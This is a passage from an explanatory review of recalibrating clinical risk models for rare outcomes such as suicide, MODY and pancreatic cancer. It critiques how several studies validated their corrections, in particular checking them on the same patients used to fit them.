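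| 20 to 100 | Intercept only | Bayesian update, or logistic recalibration if the slope is far from 1 | Bayesian update of intercept and slope, with caution about the tail |
| 100 to 300 | Intercept only | Logistic recalibration | Logistic recalibration, weighted or constrained if one threshold decides treatment |
| More than 300, with at least 50 in the tail | Intercept only | Logistic recalibration | Beta calibration or a spline |
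| Thousands, with at least 50 in every important range of risk | Intercept only | Logistic recalibration | Spline or centred isotonic regression |

If the error is smaller than the standard error of the correction, it's better to leave the model unchanged. If class balancing caused the error and the population's event fraction is known, the developer can calculate the shift without using local cases.

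### Why other patients must check the result

A correction always appears to perform well on the data used to fit it. After logistic recalibration, as with any logistic regression, the predictions have a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1 on those data, even if the fitted slope is far from the true one. On its own fitting data, isotonic regression has the lowest Brier score of any non-decreasing correction, so it would always score at least as well there as logistic recalibration and beta calibration.

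In *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026) recalibrated five diabetes models in African and Swedish cohorts and reported that this eliminated systematic miscalibration. They appear to have tested the corrections on the same participants they used to fit them, which would guarantee this result.

A recalibrated model can pass a statistical test without being adequately calibrated. Ebrahim found that only about half of the simulated models that failed one calibration test, and then passed another after recalibration, were adequately calibrated.

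Splitting a small set of cases leaves few to estimate the correction and few to test it. With 60 cases, an even split leaves 30 for each. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The analyst divides the patients into five parts, estimates the correction on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until every patient has a prediction corrected without using their own outcome. All visits by one patient must stay in the same part. If the analyst also chooses between methods or tunes a penalty, that step must be repeated in each round, using only the four parts on which the correction is estimated.

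The final correction can then use all 60 cases. Cross-validation can't show whether the correction will still hold once care or measurement practices change, so the hospital also needs to follow later patients. If the corrected model predicts 20 cases next year and its risk estimates are exactly right, the actual count will still vary by chance, usually between 12 and 29. A count outside that range is a reason to look for a cause before recalibrating again.

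## What tests of recalibration on rare outcomes found

Four studies recalibrated models for outcomes that affected between 0.1% and 0.7% of patients or visits. Three concern suicide or suicide attempts, and the fourth a genetic form of diabetes. All four report good calibration after the correction, but only the first tested the correction on visits that were not used to estimate it.

### Suicide attempts at Vanderbilt

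*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) tested a random forest that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The model uses diagnoses, medications, earlier hospital visits, age, sex, race and the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood. From June 2019 to April 2020, it calculated a risk each time an adult registered for emergency care, a hospital stay or day surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Doctors received no alerts, so the predictions couldn't affect outcomes. The study covers 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients. Of these patients, 85 had a total of 129 recorded suicide attempts, or about one attempt per 900 predictions.

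The developers had trained the forest on 3,250 people who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not. Cases made up 20% of that data but only 0.1% of real visits, so the researchers expected miscalibration. Some parts of the hospital asked every patient about suicidal thoughts (universal screening), and the study reports them separately. These are the groups with the highest predictions:

| Setting | Predicted risk | Predictions | Attempts | Observed frequency |
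|---|---|---|---|---|
| No universal screening | 2% to 24% | 6,517 | 29 | 0.45% |
| Universal screening | 4% to 36% | 3,155 | 7 | 0.22% |

Even the lowest prediction in the top group was more than four times the observed frequency without universal screening, and 18 times with it. The records omit attempts treated at other hospitals, but those would have to be more than three-quarters of all attempts to explain even the smaller gap.

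These ranges must come from uncorrected predictions, although the paper also describes a recalibration. For suicide attempts, it reports a calibration slope of 0.19 and an intercept of −5.49, which appears to be the constant *a* from the same regression as the slope. Logistic recalibration with these values would turn a prediction of 2% into 0.20%, 24% into 0.33% and 50% into 0.41%. No recalibrated prediction could have come close to 24%. Recalibrated predictions should also have a slope near 1 rather than the reported 0.19.

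The slope of 0.19 reflects the low predictions as well as the high ones. More than a third of the predictions made without universal screening were zero. Zero has no logit, so the slope depends partly on the value that replaced it.

Adjusting this random forest's predictions for the full difference in event fraction between the training data and real visits would have made them too low. The odds of being a case were about 230 times higher in the training data. Dividing the top group's predicted odds by 230 would give risks between 0.01% and 0.14%, well below the observed 0.45%. The original predictions apparently reflected only part of the difference, as often happens with random forests. The training controls also had no history of suicide attempts, unlike many of the patients a hospital sees.

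A single correction for the whole hospital would not have suited every department either. The paper reports a separate slope and intercept for each setting, from which one can work out what an uncorrected prediction of 10% meant there:

| Setting | AUROC | Risk after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical centre | 0.80 | 0.27% |
| Emergency department | 0.70 | 0.24% |
| Adult hospital | 0.84 | 0.11% |
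| Behavioural health | 0.54 | 1.4% |

A correction fitted to data from the whole centre would understate this risk about fivefold for patients in behavioural health. The model also ranked those patients barely better than chance, so even a correction fitted to them alone could do little more than assign each of them the group's average risk.

### What the Vanderbilt recalibration achieved

Walsh and colleagues fitted a logistic recalibration to the first five months of outcomes and applied it to the next five. They judged the result by the Spiegelhalter z statistic:

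z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ(1 − 2p)² × p(1 − p))

Here p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For a calibrated model, z should usually lie between −2 and 2. It was −3.1 in the five months before recalibration and 1.1 in the five months after.

When nearly all predicted risks are low, 1 − 2p is close to 1, and z is roughly the observed number of events minus the expected number, divided by the square root of the expected number. It therefore tests little more than whether the predicted total number of events is right, and a model that gave every patient the average risk would also pass.

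These two values also seem unlikely to refer to suicide attempts. Over the whole study, the uncorrected predictions had a z of −24.7 for attempts. If the two periods had similar numbers of visits, a z of −3.1 in the first would require about −32 in the second. Walsh and colleagues also tested the model against suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), which was about seven times as common, and the overall z for ideation was −1.4. That is compatible with −3.1 in the first period if the uncorrected predictions had a z of about 1.2 in the second. So if the reported values are for ideation, the improvement might have happened without any recalibration.

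The study fitted its correction to earlier visits and tested it on later ones, which is the right design. But it provides only weak evidence that recalibration fixed the predictions for suicide attempts, and no evidence about the corrected predictions for the highest-risk patients. The model may be more useful for ranking patients by risk than for estimating their probability of an attempt. In the highest-risk group across the whole centre, staff would have to screen 271 patients for each one who went on to attempt suicide, which the researchers consider feasible.

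### Suicide after self-harm in England

OxSATS (the Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm) estimates the risk that someone who comes to hospital after harming themselves will die by suicide within 12 months. Its developers built it from Swedish national registers, using 11 predictors. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16,130 people who came to an Oxford hospital between 2000 and 2018, choosing one episode at random for each person. Within a year, 106 of them (0.7%) died by suicide.

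The model ranked these patients by risk almost as well as it ranked Swedish patients, with a c-index of 0.73 compared with 0.77. But it predicted too many deaths, about 190. The paper gives the ratio of observed to expected deaths as 0.57 in one place and 0.56 in another, with slightly different intervals, and reports that the overprediction was worse at higher predicted risks.

Lagerberg and colleagues attribute the error mainly to a lower suicide rate in Oxford than in the Swedish development data, where 1.0% died. A model can stay calibrated when the rate is lower if the patients' characteristics also indicate lower risk, because it will then predict fewer deaths. But this model's average prediction in Oxford was about 1.2%, higher than the Swedish rate. Differences in the predictors may partly explain the high predictions. In Oxford, 79% of patients stayed overnight, compared with 45%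 in Sweden, and 29% had overdosed on psychiatric medication, compared with 4%. If Oxford routinely admits most such patients, an overnight stay is a weaker sign of suicide risk there than in Sweden.

The Oxford data did not record one predictor, whether patients were taking psychiatric medication, so the researchers gave everyone the Swedish average of 0.557 instead of a 0 or a 1. When they assigned zeros and ones at random in the same proportion, the O:E ratio fell to 0.52. A hospital that enters each patient's actual medication status could therefore get somewhat higher predictions than those the researchers recalibrated.

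### Why an O:E ratio of 1.00 was bound to follow

Lagerberg and colleagues then re-estimated the intercept, a shape parameter that controls how risk changes during follow-up, and a single multiplier for all the predictor effects. Afterwards the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.25, and they describe the calibration as excellent.

The update was fitted and checked on the same 16,130 people. As with logistic recalibration, this makes the expected and observed totals agree. In a survival model such as this one, the match holds for the cumulative hazard, which is almost identical to the risk when risks are around 1%.

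The interval reflects the uncertainty from having 106 deaths, so it isn't evidence that the update worked. In a second group of 16,130 similar patients, the updated model's O:E ratio would usually fall between about 0.76 and 1.31, because chance affects both the correction and the new count of deaths. The calibration plot could reveal errors that the ratio doesn't, but it divides the patients into 20 groups with an average of five deaths each. In a group with five deaths, the true risk could be anything from a third of the observed frequency to more than twice it.

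The evidence of miscalibration before the update is much stronger. The Swedish developers had not used data from these patients, and the O:E interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.70 is too far below 1 to be explained by chance. A shared correction of this size is also plausible with 106 deaths.

The updated model's accuracy depends on whether deaths of undetermined intent, which are included in the 106, count as suicides. Counting only confirmed suicides lowers the event fraction to 0.5%, or about 80 deaths, and the original O:E ratio to 0.41. A model recalibrated to 106 deaths would overpredict confirmed suicides by about a third.

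### Suicide in severe mental illness

*Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* (Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that the developers of OxMIS built to replace it. They estimate the risk of suicide within 12 months, one for people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and the other for people with bipolar disorder. The Swedish development data included 422 suicides among 48,373 people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 357 among 61,684 with bipolar disorder. The researchers then applied the unchanged models to Finnish patients, among whom about 370 of 52,117 with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders (0.7%) and about 150 of 30,444 with bipolar disorder (0.5%) died by suicide.

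The schizophrenia model had a calibration intercept of −0.165 in Finland, so its predicted odds were about 18% too high. With a standard error of 0.05, this error was unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers re-estimated the intercept. The bipolar model's intercept was 0.055, with a standard error of 0.08, and they did not change it. Both decisions follow the rule of correcting an error only when it is larger than the correction's standard error.

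They also tested the effect of capping predictions at 5%, as the original OxMIS calculator does. The table shows Emax, the largest gap between predicted and observed risk on the calibration curve, in percentage points:

| Model | Original | New intercept | With 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia-spectrum disorders | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Bipolar disorder | 7.6 | not applied | 1.9 |

Changing the intercept corrected the average error but barely helped at the highest predicted risks, where the error was largest. It multiplied everyone's odds by 0.85, which lowers a prediction of 10% only to 8.6%. Both models overestimated risks above about 3%, and correcting this would require changing the slope or fitting a curve. Before recalibration, the average error in the schizophrenia model was only 0.13 percentage points, almost exactly what overpredicting a 0.7% risk by 18% would produce.

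The cap reduced Emax more, partly because limiting predictions to 5% also limits overestimates to 5 percentage points. An error of 3.2 points is still large when no prediction exceeds 5%. If it occurs at the cap, patients with a displayed risk of 5% have a true risk of about 1.8%. Emax is also unstable, and fewer than 2% of patients had predictions in the range where the models overestimated risk.

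The study's numbers needed to evaluate suggest that the two models are calibrated differently at high predicted risks. Among patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%, about 1 in 50 (2%) of those with bipolar disorder died by suicide, less than half the lowest prediction in that group. Among those with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, about 1 in 11 (9%) did, which gives no sign of overestimation. Both frequencies are uncertain because few patients receive such high predictions, but capping predictions at 5% may correct overestimates for bipolar disorder and hide real risk for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders.

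Yu and colleagues appear to have estimated the new intercept and measured its effect in the same Finnish patients. This matters less than in the OxSATS study because they re-estimated only one number, using data on about 370 suicides. The results before correction are an external test, and they show that the models needed little adjustment for most patients.

### Monogenic diabetes: from 177 cases to 7

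Maturity-onset diabetes of the young (MODY) is a genetic form of diabetes that doctors often mistake for type 1 diabetes. Unlike people with type 1 diabetes, people with MODY do not need insulin injections. Genetic tests are expensive, so doctors need to know whom to test. Cardoso, McDonald and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of adapting a model built on case-control data to the general population of insulin-treated patients in *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease*.

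The case-control data included 177 people with MODY and 278 with type 1 diabetes. The predictors were sex, age at diagnosis, current age, having a parent with diabetes, and HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose. The second dataset came from the UNITED study, which recruited 62% of the patients in two British regions whose diabetes had begun between the ages of 1 and 30. Of the 1,171 who had started insulin within six months of diagnosis, 7 (0.6%) had MODY.

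The simplest correction, the offset, subtracts the shift in log-odds caused by enriching the sample with cases. The odds were 177/278, or 0.64, in the case-control data and 7/1,164, or 0.006, in the population. The difference between their logarithms is 4.66, so the model's intercept falls from 1.85 to −2.81, which divides every patient's predicted odds by about 106. A prediction of 90% has odds of 9, which fall to 0.085, a risk of about 8%. A prediction of 50% becomes 0.9%, and one of 99% becomes 48%.

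An online calculator already used in clinics had relied on a conversion table instead. For each cutoff, its developers calculated how much more often patients with MODY had predictions at or above it than patients without MODY, then applied Bayes' rule. Patients with predictions from 80% to 90% therefore received the average risk of everyone above 80%, including those above 90%, whose risk was much higher. This helps explain why the table overestimated risk in UNITED. The table also gave everyone in the lowest band the population average of 0.6%, so no patient could receive a below-average estimate.

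*Recalibration* used the seven population cases to estimate an intercept and a slope for the case-control model's log-odds. The estimates, −4.39 and 0.96, were close to the offset's values of −4.66 and 1. The interval for the slope was wide, from 0.49 to 1.54. With the intercept held at −4.39, slopes in that range would change a 90% prediction to between 3.5% and 27%. The results were consistent with the offset, but seven cases were too few to detect a moderate error in it.

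For *re-estimation*, the researchers fitted the five predictors to the 1,171 population patients alone, without the case-control data. Only seven of these patients were cases, so the coefficients were extremely uncertain. The estimated odds ratio for women compared with men was 116, while the case-control data gave 3.9. Re-estimation still had the highest AUROC, 0.94 compared with 0.93 for the other methods, probably because the researchers measured AUROC on the same patients they used for fitting.

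### Adding blood tests with a mixture model

Two blood tests can nearly rule out MODY. One measures C-peptide, which shows whether the body still makes its own insulin, and the other detects islet autoantibodies, which indicate the immune attack that causes type 1 diabetes. In UNITED, researchers did not genetically test the 1,075 patients who had little C-peptide or had antibodies. They tested the other 96 and found all seven cases, so MODY affected 7.3% of patients whose blood tests were compatible with it.

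The higher starting risk greatly changes the meaning of a given prediction. The next table follows a patient to whom the case-control model gives 90%:

| Method | Blood tests unknown | Blood tests compatible with MODY |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversion table | 45% | 92% |
| Offset | 8% | 53% |
| Recalibration | 9% | 41% |

For patients whose blood tests indicate type 1 diabetes, the mixture model uses earlier studies to set a prior for the risk of MODY, with a mean of about 3 in 10,000. For those whose tests don't, it recalibrates the case-control model, as in the last row. If a patient has had no blood tests, it estimates the probability of each result from their characteristics and averages the two risks accordingly.

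Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of blood test results that indicate type 1 diabetes, which would make the risk of MODY 0.03%, and a 20% chance of results compatible with MODY, which would make it 40%. The patient's overall risk of MODY is 0.8 × 0.03% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 8%. A doctor can see from this calculation that the blood tests are worth doing first, because they would either lower the risk almost to zero or raise it to 40%.

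Cardoso and colleagues checked the stability of the mixture model by drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples of the population data and refitting the model to each. Individual predictions varied less when they recalibrated the case-control coefficients than when they re-estimated everything from the population data. Even with recalibration, the range containing 95% of the bootstrap predictions was fairly wide for patients at higher risk. The test measures how much predictions depend on which patients were in the sample. It can't show that the predictions are correct, because a model that always predicted 0.6% would also be stable.

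A proposed testing rule would offer genetic testing to patients whose 95% interval extends above 10%. This rule selected 39 patients, including all seven with MODY, so 17.9% of the tests would be positive. Testing all 96 patients with compatible blood results would give a yield of 7.3%. The higher yield is encouraging, but the interval around 17.9% runs from about 9% to 33%, and finding all seven cases is compatible with a true sensitivity of only 60%. The conversion table gave an equivalent yield, so the new method's main advantage is more credible probabilities.

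Cardoso and colleagues prefer the recalibrated mixture model when population data are available, and the offset when they are not. In an artificial example where the likelihood ratios differed between the two datasets, the offset failed and recalibration worked. Their calibration plots for the real data are weak evidence for either method, because they divide seven cases among five groups. The event fraction used for the offset also came from these seven cases, which are compatible with a true prevalence between about 0.2% and 1.2%. They acknowledge that nobody had yet validated the final model on separate patients.

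### Pancreatic cancer and deaths after surgery

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, refitted a random survival forest built from records up to 2017, using data from 801,239 patients seen in 2018 and 2019. They kept the same five predictors: age, abdominal pain, and measures of weight change, liver enzymes and blood glucose. They then compared the old and refitted models in 350,677 different patients seen in 2020, of whom 253 (0.07%) developed pancreatic cancer within 18 months.

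Refitting improved calibration in most risk groups, but the 5% of patients with the highest predictions remained miscalibrated. Their predicted risk was too low, unlike in the suicide models. The researchers suspect that the pandemic caused this. Patients in the refitting data were followed up when many people were avoiding hospitals and doctors were diagnosing fewer cancers, so the refitted model would have underestimated risk once diagnoses recovered. A check on the 2018–2019 patients could not have shown this, because the temporary drop in diagnoses affected their recorded outcomes too.

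Only 40,300 of the patients from 2020 had values for all five predictors, so the researchers compared three ways of handling missing data when updating the model. The choice affected both how well the model ranked patients by risk and how well it was calibrated, so a recalibration applies to a particular way of handling missing values as well as to a particular model. Calibration was poorest for Black patients, whose risk the refitted model probably understated because it was fitted to data from all groups together.

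In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Gaba, Blyuss and colleagues (2026) modelled the risk of death within 30 days of surgery for gynaecological cancer. They fitted the model to 1,811 patients, 24 of whom died, and tested it without recalibration on 416 others, 7 of whom died. The full model predicted 5.8 deaths and a shorter version predicted 6.0. Gaba and colleagues call this "near-perfect mean calibration", but seven deaths are compatible with a true observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5.

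The same seven deaths were enough to show that POSSUM, an older general-purpose surgical score, greatly overestimated risk, but too few to show precisely by how much. POSSUM predicted 45.5 deaths. Its calibration intercept was −2.16, with an interval from −3.02 to −1.47. A hospital that recalibrated POSSUM using these patients would divide the predicted odds by about 9, but the interval is consistent with dividing by anything from about 4 to 20.

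### What each design can show

The studies differ most in whether the patients used to check a correction had also determined it:

| Study | Data used for the correction | Data used to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | Five months of visits | Visits in the next five months |
| Lagerberg and colleagues | 106 suicides | The same 106 suicides |
| Yu and colleagues | About 370 Finnish suicides | The same suicides |
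| Cardoso and colleagues | 177 case-control and 7 population cases | The same 7 population cases |
| Chen and colleagues | Patients seen in 2018–2019 | 253 cancers in patients seen in 2020 |

A recalibrated model nearly always looks well calibrated when tested on the same patients used to recalibrate it, so a poor result in such a test is informative. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* describes a model that predicts dialysis or a kidney transplant, which 2,624 people (1.4%) went on to need. The researchers recalibrated it to Swedish data, apparently the same data they tested it on, and the five-year version still underestimated risk. There were ample events, so the form of the correction was probably wrong.

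How misleading a same-patient check can be depends on the flexibility of the correction. *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation* compares several methods for an uncommon complication in children, in which fragments of a treated kidney stone block the ureter. These are the calibration slopes of an XGBoost model:

| Correction | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
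| None | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Platt scaling | 1.39 | 1.31 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Isotonic regression, post hoc | 1.01 | 0.66 |

Isotonic regression looked best in the internal data, where it also had the lowest Brier score. In the external patients, it had the highest Brier score and a lower slope than the uncorrected model. The researchers chose Platt scaling, citing a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value of 0.73 in the external patients, although its slope of 1.31 means its predictions were too moderate.

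Bootstrapping can estimate how much of a correction is due to chance without a second group of patients. *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM* used it for deaths after liver surgery and reported an optimism-corrected intercept of −0.34 and slope of 0.843. If these figures describe the recalibrated score, its predictions would still be somewhat too extreme in new patients. But like cross-validation, bootstrapping can't account for later changes in care or record-keeping.

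Testing on later patients can reveal such changes. *An explainable machine learning approach to predicting carbapenem resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* fitted a Platt correction to data from 2014 to 2024 and applied it to 1,021 records from 2025. The outcome, resistance to an important group of antibiotics, was common at 20%. Even so, the correction raised the calibration slope only from 0.40 to 0.44 and lowered the ECE only from 0.080 to 0.076.

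A later sample still needs enough events among patients with high predictions. At Vanderbilt, the top group without universal screening had 29 attempts in about ten months. At that rate, collecting 50 attempts, enough to estimate the group's average risk to within about 30%, would take around 17 months, on top of the time needed to fit the correction.
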